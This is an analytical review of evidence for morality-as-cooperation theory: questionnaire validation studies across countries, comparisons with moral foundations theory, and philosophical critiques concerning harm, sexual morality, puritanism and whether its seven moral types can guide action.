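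Comparing countries requires measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire works the same way in each of them. For example, agreeing that you should respect people older than you may reflect an attitude to authority in one country but only good manners in another, where everyone agrees whatever they think of authority. For two countries to share a structure, the questions must fall into the same groups in both and, ideally, have similar loadings. Comparing the countries' averages also requires that people with the same attitude give the same answers. Otherwise, one country could look more deferential merely because respecting older people is good manners there.

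### The questionnaire and its first tests

The questionnaire has two parts, a format that Curry and colleagues took from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In the relevance part, people rate from 0 to 100 how much considerations such as "Whether or not someone kept their promise" matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the judgement part, they rate their agreement with statements such as "You should always put the interests of your family first". Each part has 21 questions, three for each type.

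Curry and colleagues chose these questions from a pool of 154, using the answers of 1,392 British adults. Another 1,042 British adults answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 2016, 469 Americans answered both questionnaires, and 137 of them retook both a month later. The table shows how well each theory's own model fitted, with seven factors for morality-as-cooperation and five for moral foundations theory.

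| Questionnaire and part | Country | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | Reliability (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, relevance | UK | good | acceptable | good | .76–.86 |
| Cooperation, relevance | US | good | acceptable | good | .76–.88 |
| Cooperation, judgement | UK | mediocre | unacceptable | good | .53–.83 |
| Cooperation, judgement | US | mediocre | unacceptable | good | .64–.86 |
| Foundations, relevance | UK | mediocre | acceptable | good | .60–.75 |
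| Foundations, relevance | US | mediocre | unacceptable | good | .66–.77 |
| Foundations, judgement | UK | mediocre | unacceptable | good | .28–.68 |
| Foundations, judgement | US | unacceptable | unacceptable | good | .44–.75 |

The relevance part of the cooperation questionnaire met all three standards in both countries, and exploratory analysis sorted its questions into the seven expected groups in each. Americans' answers were stable over the month, with correlations of .79 to .89 between the two occasions.

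The judgement part did worse. Its CFI was too low in both countries, and in Britain it was rated the same on three measures of fit as the judgement part of the rival questionnaire. Exploratory analysis still found the seven types in the British answers, but it found only five factors in the American ones, because group merged with reciprocity and heroism merged with deference. When Curry and colleagues set the software to look for seven factors, the seven types appeared in the American answers too. The rival's five foundations did not appear in either country, even when the software was set to look for five.

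The two parts also don't combine well. A model with seven factors behind all 42 answers failed in both countries. The best-fitting model had 14 factors because it treated, for example, finding family relevant and agreeing with statements about family as separate but related attitudes. A model with seven types and two extra factors for the question format met every standard in Britain but fell short on CFI in the United States. The claim that people's answers divide into seven types is therefore well supported only for the relevance part.

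For most types, people who scored high on the relevance questions also tended to score high on the judgement statements, but this was not true of fairness and property. The reason may be the wording. The relevance questions about fairness are about someone taking more than others or showing favouritism, whereas one of the judgement statements is that current levels of inequality are unfair, which is a political opinion. The relevance questions about property mention vandalism and keeping other people's things, but the judgement statements are all about possible exceptions, such as stealing food when starving, which someone who hates vandalism could still accept.

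The relevance part may also have succeeded partly because its questions repeat each other. Its three questions about heroism ask whether someone acted heroically, showed courage or was brave, and two of its questions about reciprocity ask whether someone kept a promise or did what they had agreed to do. People will give similar answers to such similar questions. Three questions about turning up on time, arriving promptly and not being late would probably produce a factor for punctuality, but that wouldn't show that punctuality is a basic type of morality. The judgement statements are more varied, which makes them a harder test.

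Curry and colleagues also chose the 42 questions partly for how well each one correlated with others of its type, then tested the model on the same British answers. This favoured the model in Britain, though not in the later American sample. They excluded 59% of the Americans who opened the survey, mostly for missing an instruction to skip a question. Excluding careless answers makes sense, but it means the American result applies to people who read surveys closely.

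### Tests in other countries

Researchers elsewhere have mostly repeated this pattern:

| Country | People | Relevance part | Judgement part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye (2021) | 445 | Met the usual standards; alpha .69–.89 | Did not meet them |
| Iran (2025) | 552 | Good fit; alpha above .70 except fairness (.66) | Good fit, but slightly worse; alpha below .60 for heroism, fairness and property |
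| Brazil | 223 and 590 | Good fit and reliability; invariant with a US sample | Acceptable reliability; weaker and unstable fit |
| Italy (2026) | 693 | Supported seven factors | Supported seven factors |

*Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* (2021) found, as the original study did, that the seven types fit the relevance part of the questionnaire but not the judgement part or the questionnaire as a whole. Italy is the main exception. *Mapping Moral Dimensions in Italy* (Frisari, Kosic and Vecchione, 2026) found support for the seven types in both parts.

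The Brazilian result is the most useful evidence of shared structure because it directly compares countries. *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil* reports that the relevance part of the questionnaire was invariant between Americans and Brazilians in two separate Brazilian samples. Finding seven factors in each country separately is weaker evidence, because the questions can still mean different things in different countries.

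In *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran*, Nejat and Hazrati found that a simpler model also fitted well. It grouped fairness, property and reciprocity under one broader factor, and group, family and heroism under another. Moral foundations researchers have long used a similar division between values that protect individuals and values that bind groups. The Iranian result does not refute morality-as-cooperation, because people can distinguish seven types even if those types fall into two broader groups. But it suggests that the types are less independent than the theory predicts.

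Nejat and Hazrati also found that the judgement part correlated more strongly than the relevance part with other questionnaires about the same values. The American data show a similar tendency. For example, the relevance part explained 14% of the variation in a separate measure of people's commitment to returning favours, while the judgement part explained 34%. The judgement part may therefore reveal more about what people value, even though it fits the seven-factor model less well.

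All these researchers used translations of the same questions, so if the English relevance questions fit partly because they are repetitive, the translations probably fit partly for the same reason. The samples also consisted largely of people who answer online surveys, so we can learn little from them about the small-scale societies that make up much of the ethnographic record.

Jessen and colleagues have started again with a modified questionnaire, the Morality as Cooperation–Deviance Relevance Scale. *Study 2 Validation Study* (Jessen, Kühnen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with both older questionnaires in a sample of 2,326 Germans. *Study 3 Cross-Cultural Study* (2025) collected answers from 2,982 people in Egypt, Germany, Japan and the United States and tested for measurement invariance. The catalogue entries for both studies describe the data but not the results. If the types were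 invariant across those four countries, that would be better evidence of shared structure than any of the single-country studies.

### The record of moral foundations theory

The five-factor model of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has fit poorly in several countries. Curry and colleagues list tests with a comparative fit index (CFI) of .88 in Italy, .83 in New Zealand, .78 in Türkiye, and .68 in both Korea and Sweden, all below the usual minimum.

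A short version with 20 questions did even worse among students in 27 countries. In each of the first nine countries, the estimated correlation between at least two of the foundations was above 1. That is impossible for a real correlation, and it usually means that the model has separate categories for things that people's answers don't separate. The researchers then regrouped the questions to fit the data. The new model ran in six of the next nine countries but only two of the last nine. The samples were fairly small, from 139 to 411 people, and everyone saw the questions in the same order, so the full version might have done better.

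This was a much harder test than the cooperation questionnaire has been given. The results for its seven types come from six countries, and only the Brazilian researchers report invariance with another country. Its better record is encouraging, but the two questionnaires' records are not directly comparable.

Moral foundations researchers have since replaced their questionnaire with a revised version, the MFQ-2, which has 36 statements and which they developed with people from 25 populations. *The immorality of too much money* reports its reliability in 20 nations. In Argentina and Belgium, for example, alpha ranged from .68 to .88. Wild and Möhring (2025) analysed answers from more than 1,000 trainee teachers in Ghana and found early signs that the questionnaire is valid there, but no strong support for grouping its foundations into individual and group values.

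The fairest comparison so far comes from Türkiye, where 1,099 people answered MFQ-2 and the relevance part of the cooperation questionnaire. Both did very well:

| Questionnaire | Factors | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFQ-2 | 6 | .990 | .030 |
| Cooperation, relevance part | 7 | .997 | .026 |

These figures come from a flexible method that lets every question load on every factor, which makes a good fit easier to achieve. Under the stricter method that Curry and colleagues used, the RMSEA for MFQ-2 rises to about .07, which is only mediocre. Scores on the six foundations were also closely correlated. Sorting people by their answers produced one group with high scores on all six and another with low scores on all six.

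MFQ-2 explained an average of 12% of the variation in other measures, such as religiosity and political ideology, while the cooperation questionnaire explained 5%. But the cooperation questionnaire better predicted generosity in games played for money.

The same people's answers therefore fitted two different lists of moral types, because each model only had to explain answers to the questions its own theorists wrote. If a questionnaire doesn't ask about bravery, no analysis of the answers will find it. A better test would analyze both sets of questions together and see how they group. For instance, questions about deference and authority should group together, while questions about care should either form their own factor or divide among the cooperative types.

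### Whether there are seven

The questionnaire can't show that there are exactly seven types, because Curry and colleagues wrote questions about seven. For each type they concentrated on one main value, so heroism covers bravery but not generosity. They suggest testing other parts of reciprocity in future research, such as trust, gratitude, guilt, apology and forgiveness. None of the existing questions is about revenge. If people who believe in returning favours are often against returning injuries, adding questions about revenge would split reciprocity in two.

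Fairness might also be split. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that their questions treat it as equality and ignore merit. MFQ-2 has separate foundations for equality and for proportionality, which means rewarding people according to what they contribute. In the Turkish sample, people who valued proportionality did better on tests of reflective thinking, while those who valued equality tended to do worse. With a fuller set of questions, researchers might find eight or nine types instead of seven.

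Loyalty may also be more than one type. When researchers tested MFQ-2 in Britain and the United States, loyalty to country and loyalty to clan formed separate factors. This resembles the distinction between group and family in morality-as-cooperation, and is some evidence for that theory. But the questions about the group type mostly concern the local community, so patriotism could also be separate from loyalty to the local community.

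Other results suggest that there are fewer than seven types. *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning* used one relevance question for each type. After the researchers left out fairness and property, a single general factor explained the other five answers well (CFI = .991). One question per type is too few to separate the types, but the result shows that people who care more about one of family, group, reciprocity, heroism and deference tend to care more about the others. Fairness and property, which fitted worst here, are also the types whose relevance and judgement scores were unrelated in the original study.

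Curry and colleagues also suggest that the seven types combine into more complex values, with 21 possible pairs and 35 possible sets of three. Family and deference might combine to form filial piety, for example. This makes it harder to say what would count as evidence against the list of seven. If questions about filial piety formed their own factor, a critic could call it an eighth type, while a supporter could call it a combination of two of the seven. They could settle this by checking whether people's scores on family and deference predict their scores on filial piety. If those scores don't predict it, filial piety is not a combination of the two.

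### What a good fit leaves open

Two populations can have the same seven factors but opposite priorities. Factor analysis uses correlations, which stay the same if everyone in a country rates family 20 points higher and property 20 points lower. The questionnaire's two parts also rank the types differently for the same people. Among the 469 Americans, fairness had the lowest average of the seven types in the relevance part (62) and the highest in the judgement part (78).

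Factors also describe how people differ, so a type that everyone valued equally would not produce a factor. If everyone in a country gave the highest rating to every question about family, the answers would have no correlations and the analysis would find no family factor, even though family would be the most widely shared value there.

A separate factor also does not show that a type has a separate evolved basis. Parents may care more than other people about all the family questions, and shopkeepers about all the property questions, because of the lives they lead. Answers to the family and property questions would then form separate factors even if everyone had learned their morals through one general capacity.

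Researchers have looked for an evolved basis more directly by studying twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' answers correlate at .40 and fraternal twins' at .25, genes account for roughly twice the difference, or 30% of the variation. Health & Medicine Week's *Modular Morals* (2024) summarises a preprint that applied this approach to the seven types in a large sample of twins. Several separate heritable influences seemed to affect the answers, and models with fewer than seven factors fitted poorly. The researchers also needed a general factor that affected all the types, but its heritability was not statistically significant, and it may only reflect a tendency to give high ratings.

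This fits separate evolved dispositions better than one general capacity. But twin studies of morality don't always agree. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* notes that the only direct test published by then, which used measures from moral foundations theory, had found little genetic influence. A later twin study of the same theory found a general moral factor with a heritability of 40%.

Heritability also concerns differences between people, not what they have in common. Genes give nearly everybody ten fingers, but they explain little of the variation in that number, because most people with fewer lost them in accidents. So we can't tell whether valuing bravery is part of human nature by finding out whether differences in how much people value it are heritable.

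Brain scans have not settled the question either. In *Modular morals*, Wilkinson, Curry and colleagues (2024) combined the results of earlier imaging studies related to the seven types and found evidence for a mixture of specialised and general mechanisms. They then compared 607 people's answers to the relevance part with the volume of grey matter throughout their brains, and found no reliable association between any of the seven types and volume in any region. They conclude that the mechanisms behind morality either have no particular location in the brain or have one that does not affect grey matter volume.

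## Whether all of morality is about cooperation

Morality-as-cooperation is the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. It implies both that people judge cooperative conduct to be morally good and that all the conduct people judge morally has something to do with cooperation. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other, just as finding that every dog in a town has a licence doesn't show that every licensed animal is a dog.

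The ethnographic surveys tested only whether people approve of cooperation. In the 60-society study, 2,699 of the paragraphs contained no judgement about any of the seven types, and nobody recorded what else people praised or condemned in them. Many of these paragraphs may contain no moral judgement, since the archive's "Norms" label also covers ordinary customs. But Curry and colleagues report coming across morals about laziness, honesty, chastity, hospitality, gossip, purity and what gods and ancestors expect, and say it remains to be seen whether the theory can explain these. To test whether all of morality is about cooperation, researchers would have to code every moral judgement in the paragraphs and count how many fit none of the seven types.

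No one has done this, so the argument has turned on particular cases that critics raised in their comments on the study.

### Hitting a stranger and burying the dead

Bloom's simplest case is walking up to someone and hitting them in the face. He writes that you will have a lot to answer for if you do this anywhere in the world, and that even the youngest babies researchers can test disapprove of such attacks. This disapproval may therefore be closer to the core of morality than valuing bravery or respecting possessions, which develop later.

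Curry and colleagues reply that harm isn't a basic moral violation, because people's view of it depends on the cooperative context. They expect people to condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and see harm as neutral in pure competition, such as some rivalry over mates and some conflict between groups. Their account has an advantage over a bare rule against harm, which, as Prinz pointed out, needs a long list of exceptions.

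But it is unclear which type of cooperation a punch violates. The attacker and the victim may be strangers with nothing to divide, exchange or fight over. The closest match in the codebook is property, which includes respecting people's "personal space". That would make a punch a kind of trespass, which is unlikely to be the victim's complaint. The claim about competition is also doubtful, since people condemn soldiers who torture prisoners. Curry and colleagues could say that both armies gain if each spares its prisoners, so war isn't pure competition. That is plausible, but then the prediction is useful only if researchers can identify purely competitive conflicts without first looking at what people condemn.

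Bloom also asks whether people in any culture are indifferent to what happens to the corpse of a loved one. Curry and colleagues answer that people moralise disgust only when it helps solve a cooperative problem. Avoiding rotten food protects only oneself, so it isn't a moral matter, but an abandoned corpse can infect neighbours.

Disease can't fully explain why people care how the dead are treated, because they also care about ashes and century-old bones. Family duty doesn't easily explain it either, because Hamilton's rule depends on the benefit to the relative, and a dead brother can't have more children. A funeral could still serve cooperation among the living by showing that the mourners are loyal. If that is why people care, they should mind the mistreatment of a corpse much less when the dead person left no family or friends and nobody will ever find out.

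### Sexual morals as cooperation about sex

Bloom calls a cooperative account of sexual morality a "nonstarter". He writes that when people are outraged at a man caught having sex with a pig, they are hardly upset that he is a bad cooperator. Bloom thinks much of sexual morality is a biological accident in which people feel disgust, which evolved for other purposes, and mistake it for a moral reaction.

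Curry and colleagues accept that researchers understand sexual morality poorly. They suggest that it consists of solutions to problems of cooperation in sexual life, and sketch an explanation under each of the seven types:

| Type | Possible explanation of a sexual norm |
|---|---|
| Family | Inbreeding harms close relatives' reproduction, so incest is wrong |
| Group | Couples raise children as a team, so marriage is good and promiscuity threatens it |
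| Reciprocity | Partners exchange fidelity for support, so adultery is cheating |
| Heroism | Rivals compete by displaying attractive traits, so signs of being a poor mate are shameful |
| Deference | Elders arrange marriages, so eloping is disobedient |
| Fairness | Monogamy shares out partners equally, so it is better than polygamy |
| Property | A partner has a prior claim, so luring someone away is theft |

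The explanation of adultery is convincing, because adultery usually breaks a promise. Curry and colleagues also note that some societies have treated rape as a form of theft. That may explain why a father or husband felt wronged, but it doesn't explain why people think the woman was wronged. They offer no explanation for the condemnation of homosexuality, though Bloom had listed it.

Solitary acts are the hardest to explain. Curry and colleagues suggest that people look down on masturbation and bestiality in men as signs that they can't attract a mate, and on masturbation in women because it goes with a taste for casual sex. In *A broader theory of cooperation can better explain “purity”* (2023), Curry and Daniel Sznycer report that people judge sexually unattractive traits to be morally bad, even apart from any lack of self-control. This supports the general idea, but people find plenty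 of traits unattractive without treating them as sins. A more direct test would be to describe the man with the pig as handsome, successful and popular with women. If people condemned him just as strongly, his value as a mate would not explain their outrage.

### Cows, kidneys and the runaway trolley

Smith and Kurzban argue that many moral rules have nothing to do with cooperation and leave everyone worse off. One of their examples is the Indian ban on killing cows, which they say has led to overgrazing and starvation among people and cattle. Another is the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents a trade that could benefit buyer and seller. They think people oppose kidney sales because they regard the human body as sacred, rather than out of concern that sales would exploit the poor or discourage donation.

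Curry and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the ban on killing cows. People may think of the cow as a mother, treat it as a symbol of their group, feel grateful for what it provides, or display wealth by keeping it. These explanations lead to different predictions. If gratitude is the reason, people should protect milking cows more than bulls. If the cow is a group symbol, the ban should matter most where Hindus live beside people who eat beef. Nobody has yet tested the four explanations against one another.

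Curry and colleagues say of kidney sales only that cooperative strategies can go wrong when people face problems that didn't exist while those strategies evolved. Transplants are new, but their novelty doesn't explain why people object to selling a kidney and not to donating one.

The trolley problem raises a different difficulty, because people judge it wrong to kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley, although saving five seems the greater benefit. Smith and Kurzban contrast this judgment with the behavior of the burying beetle, which kills some of its larvae and feeds them to the rest. They also cite an experiment in which people were more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, but judged the two acts equally wrong. If morality were a means of helping kin, people should have judged the killing that saved their siblings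 less harshly.

Curry and colleagues reply that evolved strategies work as rules, such as "don't attack members of your group", rather than as calculations of the best outcome. This explains the trolley judgements well, since a simple rule will sometimes give a bad result. But it conflicts with their prediction that people condemn cooperation only when it obstructs some larger form of cooperation. They say the underlying test is always "Does this behavior promote cooperation?", yet people who follow fixed rules will sometimes reject the larger benefit, as they do in the trolley cases. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to say when people follow the rule and when they weigh the results.

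### Autonomy, ritual and a worthwhile life

Wong agrees that fostering cooperation is a core function of morality, but suggests that morality also helps people organise their own conflicting motives around ideals of character and a worthwhile life. His examples include autonomy, meaning the freedom to pursue one's own idea of such a life, and Confucian ritual. Confucians value proper ways of greeting, eating and mourning partly because these customs express respect, which serves cooperation, but also for the grace and spontaneity of someone who has mastered them.

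Curry and colleagues say that people have many goals, only some of which are cooperative, and that only the cooperative ones are moral according to the theory. They don't look for a cooperative problem behind these examples. A fulfilling life may also need beauty and autonomy, but in their view that doesn't make them part of morality.

This makes the converse claim true by definition. In the 60-society study, conduct counted as moral if people described it as good, virtuous or a duty. By that standard, a Confucian's view that graceful mourning is a virtue is evidence against the theory, and Curry and colleagues can't use the theory itself to dismiss that view as non-moral.

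Autonomy is an even more important omission. The anthropologist Richard Shweder distinguished moral thinking about autonomy, community and divinity, and Bentahila and colleagues report that people in Western countries appeal to autonomy more than to the other two. Some moral thinking about autonomy concerns harm and fairness, which cooperation could explain. But autonomy also includes what Curry and colleagues describe as the freedom not to be coerced into "other people's cooperative schemes", including a hermit's right to live alone and not cooperate.

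### Whether the replies could fit any norm

In replying to Bloom and to Smith and Kurzban, Curry and colleagues mostly take a norm that seems unrelated to cooperation and suggest a type of cooperation it might serve. As with the apparent exceptions in the ethnographies, having seven types to choose from makes this easy. If Indians had a duty to slaughter cows at festivals instead of a ban on killing them, one could just as easily say that the slaughter feeds the group, honours the elders and displays wealth.

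They also allow that a norm may be a by-product of mental mechanisms that evolved for cooperation. This weakens the claim, because a norm that does nothing for cooperation, or even ruins everyone who follows it, would no longer be enough to disprove it.

One way to test the explanations would be to give people who know the theory a list of norms from unfamiliar societies, half of them reversed, along with facts about how each society lives. If the theory has content, they should tell the actual norms from the reversed ones more often than chance. If they can explain both equally well, we learn nothing from the explanations about why people hold the norms.

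Curry and colleagues make one testable prediction, which is that conduct unconnected to any particular type of cooperation won't form a moral type of its own. They name harm and disgust as examples. If questionnaires in many countries showed that attitudes to harm or purity varied independently of all seven types, the theory would be wrong about the structure of morality, even if people everywhere approved of cooperation.

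### Harm, care and purity

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that morality is based on harm rather than cooperation. In their theory of dyadic morality, every moral judgement comes from perceiving that someone intentionally causes another being to suffer. According to the theory, people who condemn an apparently harmless act do so because they believe it causes harm. In *Moral disciplining*, Fitouchi, André and Baumard (2022) cite a study in which people condemned sexual acts such as oral sex more strongly the more harmful they thought the acts were. Sensitivity to disgust made no difference once the researchers accounted for perceived harm. This is evidence for Gray's theory, though people who already think an act is wrong may call it harmful to justify their view.

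Gray's theory easily explains why people condemn a punch, but Gray also has to identify a victim for every act of cowardice or disrespect, just as Curry has to identify a cooperative problem behind every taboo. In a reply to Gray published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, moral foundations theorists agree that harm is central to the morality of educated Westerners, and say they have reported this since 1993, but they deny that harm is all there is to morality, even in the West.

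Moral foundations theory has separate foundations for care, which covers suffering, and purity, which covers chastity, piety and cleanliness. Curry and colleagues object that "care" is too general, because it combines kinds of help that evolved for different reasons, such as caring for one's child and helping an ally.

Researchers have struggled to define purity. Gray and three co-authors reviewed 158 papers for *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022) and found about nine meanings of the term. In 137 of the papers, impurity involved eliciting disgust. But Fitouchi and colleagues point out that experimenters have tested "lust" with stories about a man who masturbates in a dead chicken, whereas medieval Christian writers worried about the intensity of sexual pleasure. They also cite large replications in which making people feel disgusted did not make their moral judgements harsher.

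### A cooperative explanation of puritanism

Fitouchi and colleagues therefore study a narrower subject, which they call puritanical morality. It includes condemning lust, gluttony, drink, drugs, gambling and some music and dancing, and praising modesty, self-discipline and piety. They ask why these views so often occur together, and why people condemn pleasures that have no victim.

They answer that people see self-control as necessary for cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating brings a larger reward now and cooperating brings larger rewards later, so impatience makes cheating more attractive. Suppose two people have a 90% chance of meeting again, and one of them values a reward at the next meeting 90% as much as the same reward today. Future rewards then have an effective weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is above the two-thirds threshold for tit-for-tat, so she does best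 by cooperating. If she values the later reward only 70% as much, the weight falls to 0.63, and she does better by cheating every other time.

People don't calculate this, but Fitouchi and colleagues argue that they expect impulsive people to cheat. On their account, people also believe that drinking weakens self-control for an evening and that habitual indulgence weakens it permanently, so they condemn otherwise harmless pleasures that they expect to lead to adultery, violence or shirking. In North India, for example, ethnographers found that people thought a man addicted to sweets would be unable to resist other temptations, including cheating and stealing. The theory doesn't depend on whether indulgence really has these effects.

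Fitouchi and Nettle (2025), in *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control*, tested this in five experiments with more than 3,000 people. Participants thought that someone who began to have more sex, eat more, drink more alcohol and spend more time idle, without harming anyone, would become more likely to cheat. Their expectation that the person would lose self-control accounted for this. To address the possibility that participants simply thought badly of people who choose to indulge, one experiment asked them to predict the results of a scientific study in which one group was made to indulge more than a similar control group. They still expected the indulgent group to cheat more.

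In another experiment, participants thought that relaxing the rules on sex, food and alcohol in a village would reduce cooperation, yet they judged enforcing puritanical bans even more negatively. So believing that pleasure weakens cooperation may lead people to disapprove of indulgence but not to want it banned.

This theory is easier to test than Curry's replies about sex, because Fitouchi and colleagues say in advance what would refute it. If people who think a pleasure weakens self-control don't condemn it more than other people do, the explanation fails for that pleasure. The theory also explains cases that Curry's table does not, such as Christian condemnation of married couples who had sex too often. But it gives little support to the seven types, because Fitouchi and colleagues believe that a single mental system for cooperation produces all moral judgements.

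Other researchers disagreed with them in several ways:

- Graham, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism*, say that the purity foundation was never supposed to be unrelated to cooperation. They reject the further step from a cooperative function to a single mental system.
- *Moralistic punishment is not for cooperation* (2023) describes the core of puritanism as cruel punishment for harmless actions, which leaves both sides worse off.
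- *Puritanical morality* (2023) argues that historically these values were a means of coercion and control.
- Giner-Sorolla and Myers think people judge cooperativeness by whether someone follows the group's goals, for which rules about abstaining are only one possible sign.

Kollareth and Russell (2023) were more favourable. They had found that purity violations overlap with other moral violations and that neither disgust nor a sense of a tainted soul distinguishes the two.

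Coercion is the most serious objection to any claim that people share these values. If priests or husbands impose a dress code, women's obedience shows little about what they think is right. Fitouchi and colleagues reply to a related argument by noting that puritanical societies also condemned men's lust, but rulers can coerce men too. Researchers would need to privately ask the people burdened by a rule whether they think it is moral.

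Some purity judgements also have no obvious connection to self-control. For example, someone who spends weeks planning to desecrate an enemy's grave has a lot of self-control. *The immorality of too much money* reports that Americans who care more about purity are also more likely to moralise excessive happiness and excessive competence. It is hard to see how excessive competence would make someone a worse partner to cooperate with.

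### Animals and distant strangers

Many people think it is wrong to torture a stray dog, and good to pay for the treatment of a sick child on another continent whom they will never meet. The models behind the seven types don't directly explain either view. The dog is not a relative, so r (relatedness) in Hamilton's rule is effectively zero, and the rule doesn't favour helping the dog however much it would benefit. The child will have no chance to return the donor's favour. Neither the dog nor the child has any bargaining power or anything the person helping wants.

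Supporters of the theory could explain such concern in at least three ways. The first uses Curry and colleagues' idea that generosity is a display, like bravery. This may explain why people admire large donations and like to make them in public. It doesn't explain why they condemn cruelty, because a man who leaves stray dogs alone isn't displaying anything.

People might also condemn cruelty to animals because they see it as a sign that someone will mistreat people, much as Fitouchi and colleagues think people condemn gluttony as a step towards cheating. Kant gave a similar reason for being kind to animals. To test this, researchers could describe a man who tortures dogs but is and always will be fair and kind to people. If participants believed the description and still condemned him as strongly as they would any other man who tortures dogs, they would be objecting to what he did to the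 dogs.

Finally, concern for animals could be a by-product of parental care, triggered by large eyes and helpless cries. This would explain why people care more about seal pups than about fish. But it would also mean that moral concern for animals isn't about cooperation and only grew out of a disposition that evolved to help kin.

Theories based on harm or care explain these cases more simply, since dogs and distant children can suffer. These theories have more trouble explaining why people favour some over others, which Curry's theory predicts. Most people spend far more on their own children than on strangers' children in much greater need, and eat animals that suffered on farms.

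Concern for those outside one's own circle is common. Universalism, Schwartz's type for the welfare of all people and of nature, ranked near the top across nations. But Schwartz's items for universalism also include equality and social justice, so its high ranking may partly reflect fairness. To separate this concern from fairness, researchers could ask people about the seven types and also about concern for those who can never reciprocate, such as wild animals and people in distant countries. If answers to the added questions varied independently of all seven types, morality-as-cooperation would be missing a type.

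## Whether the seven types are too thin to guide action

Even if people everywhere share the seven types, and the types cover all of morality, they may still be too general to help anyone decide what to do. Philosophers call such general ideas "thin". The complaint has three parts:

- The types leave open what counts as an instance of them, so two people can both respect property but disagree about what is theft.
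- The list doesn't settle which type should prevail when two of them conflict.
- People's support for the types predicts little of what they do.

### Two meanings of "thin"

The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished thick from thin ethical concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). "Good", "right" and "ought" are thin, because they evaluate an action without describing it. Treachery, brutality and courage are thick, because they do both. Someone who calls an act treacherous condemns it and also reports that it betrayed somebody's trust.

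The political philosopher Michael Walzer used the words differently in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He begins with television pictures of people marching through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Watching from America, he understood at once that they wanted an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. He calls what he shared with them a thin morality. He couldn't have learned from the signs how the marchers would want to organise schools or health care, which would depend on the thick morality of their own history and culture. Walzer thinks the thick morality comes first, because people grow up with a whole way of life and discover only on special occasions, such as this march, how much of it they share with outsiders.

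Most of the seven types are fairly thick in Williams's sense, because calling someone brave or loyal describes them as well as praising them. They are also thin in Walzer's sense, because they are what remains after we set aside the differences between cultures. So the types have content, and the question is whether they have enough to guide a choice.

### A father steals a sheep

In the *Analects* (13.18), the Duke of She tells Confucius about a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, upright fathers cover up for their sons and upright sons cover up for their fathers. The later Confucian Xunzi, whom Wong contrasts with Confucius, thought that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Xunzi was stating a general principle, but a son who applied it to the stolen sheep case might well agree with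 the duke.

The duke and Confucius both admire uprightness but think it requires opposite conduct. The seven types don't settle their disagreement either. The table applies the examples of conduct in the 60-society study's codebook to the son's choice.

| Type | Reason not to report the father | Reason to report him |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Side with your family in a dispute | Take responsibility for what your relatives do |
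| Group | Keep the peace in the village | Help the owner, who is a neighbour |
| Reciprocity | Repay your father for raising you | Make amends to the owner |
| Heroism | Risk punishment to protect him | Face your family's anger |
| Deference | Respect your father | Obey the duke |
| Fairness | Negotiate a private settlement | Avoid favouritism |
| Property | None | Respect the owner's claim |

Six of the seven types can support either choice, and the codebook doesn't weight them. The list still gives the son some guidance. It rules out helping his father steal a second sheep. It also suggests persuading his father to return the first sheep or pay for it, which is better than silence or testimony because it would satisfy family, reciprocity, fairness and property together. The list stops helping if the father refuses and the duke asks the son directly what happened.

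A fixed ranking of the types would not solve the problem, because one person's priorities can change with the situation. In *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus (2022) describe a civil servant who generally puts fairness before loyalty. He will probably refuse to bypass the proper procedure to give a friend a permit. But if the friend and a stranger are drowning and he can save only one, he will save his friend rather than toss a coin.

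The 60-society study offers little help with priorities because it recorded only whether a value was present. Curry and colleagues found 18 conflicts in the ethnographies, but none set family against property, as the stolen sheep case does.

### Whether the larger cooperation wins

Morality-as-cooperation does have a rule for conflicts, which is that people approve of whatever serves the larger form of cooperation. Curry and colleagues use it to explain why people condemn loyal bank robbers but may admire an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime. The rule predicts people's judgements and isn't meant as advice, but the son could use it as advice by asking which choice would support the larger form of cooperation.

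The son would first need to know how to measure "larger". If it means the number of people involved, the village outweighs the family and he should report his father. If it means total benefit, the answer depends on figures he doesn't have. Suppose reporting would destroy cooperation between father and son worth 50 units over the rest of their lives. Reporting would still serve the larger cooperation if it deterred enough theft to save each of 100 other households 1 unit, for a total of 100. If it saved each household only 0.3 units, for a total of 30, keeping quiet would serve the larger cooperation.

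The models behind the seven types don't supply the missing measure. Each one shows which outcomes are stable among the players of a particular game, but the son is playing several games at once, with his father, the owner and the duke. The models also don't show how to compare one player's gain with another's. Hamilton's rule would give a benefit to the father half weight and a benefit to unrelated villagers no weight. That weighting makes sense for explaining how genes spread, but few people would accept it as a way to decide whether to report a crime.

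Both sides can also claim that the rule supports them. The duke could argue that nobody will raise sheep or trade with strangers if families hide thieves. A follower of Confucius could argue that people learn loyalty at home, so a state that turns sons into informers undermines the loyalty it depends on. These claims are partly factual, so evidence about theft and family life could make one more plausible. But the duke and the Confucian would still need to agree on which effects to count.

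Wong suspects that "cooperation" is too indeterminate for such judgements. He points out that a practice can become common through a set of accidents, so even if most families in a society cover up for thieves, that doesn't show that covering up promotes cooperation there better than the alternatives. He also doubts that any framework can justify a single correct answer to every serious conflict of values. His other example is Antigone, who has a duty to bury her brother although the king has forbidden it. Wong concludes that pluralism may be more defensible than extreme relativism or strict universalism.

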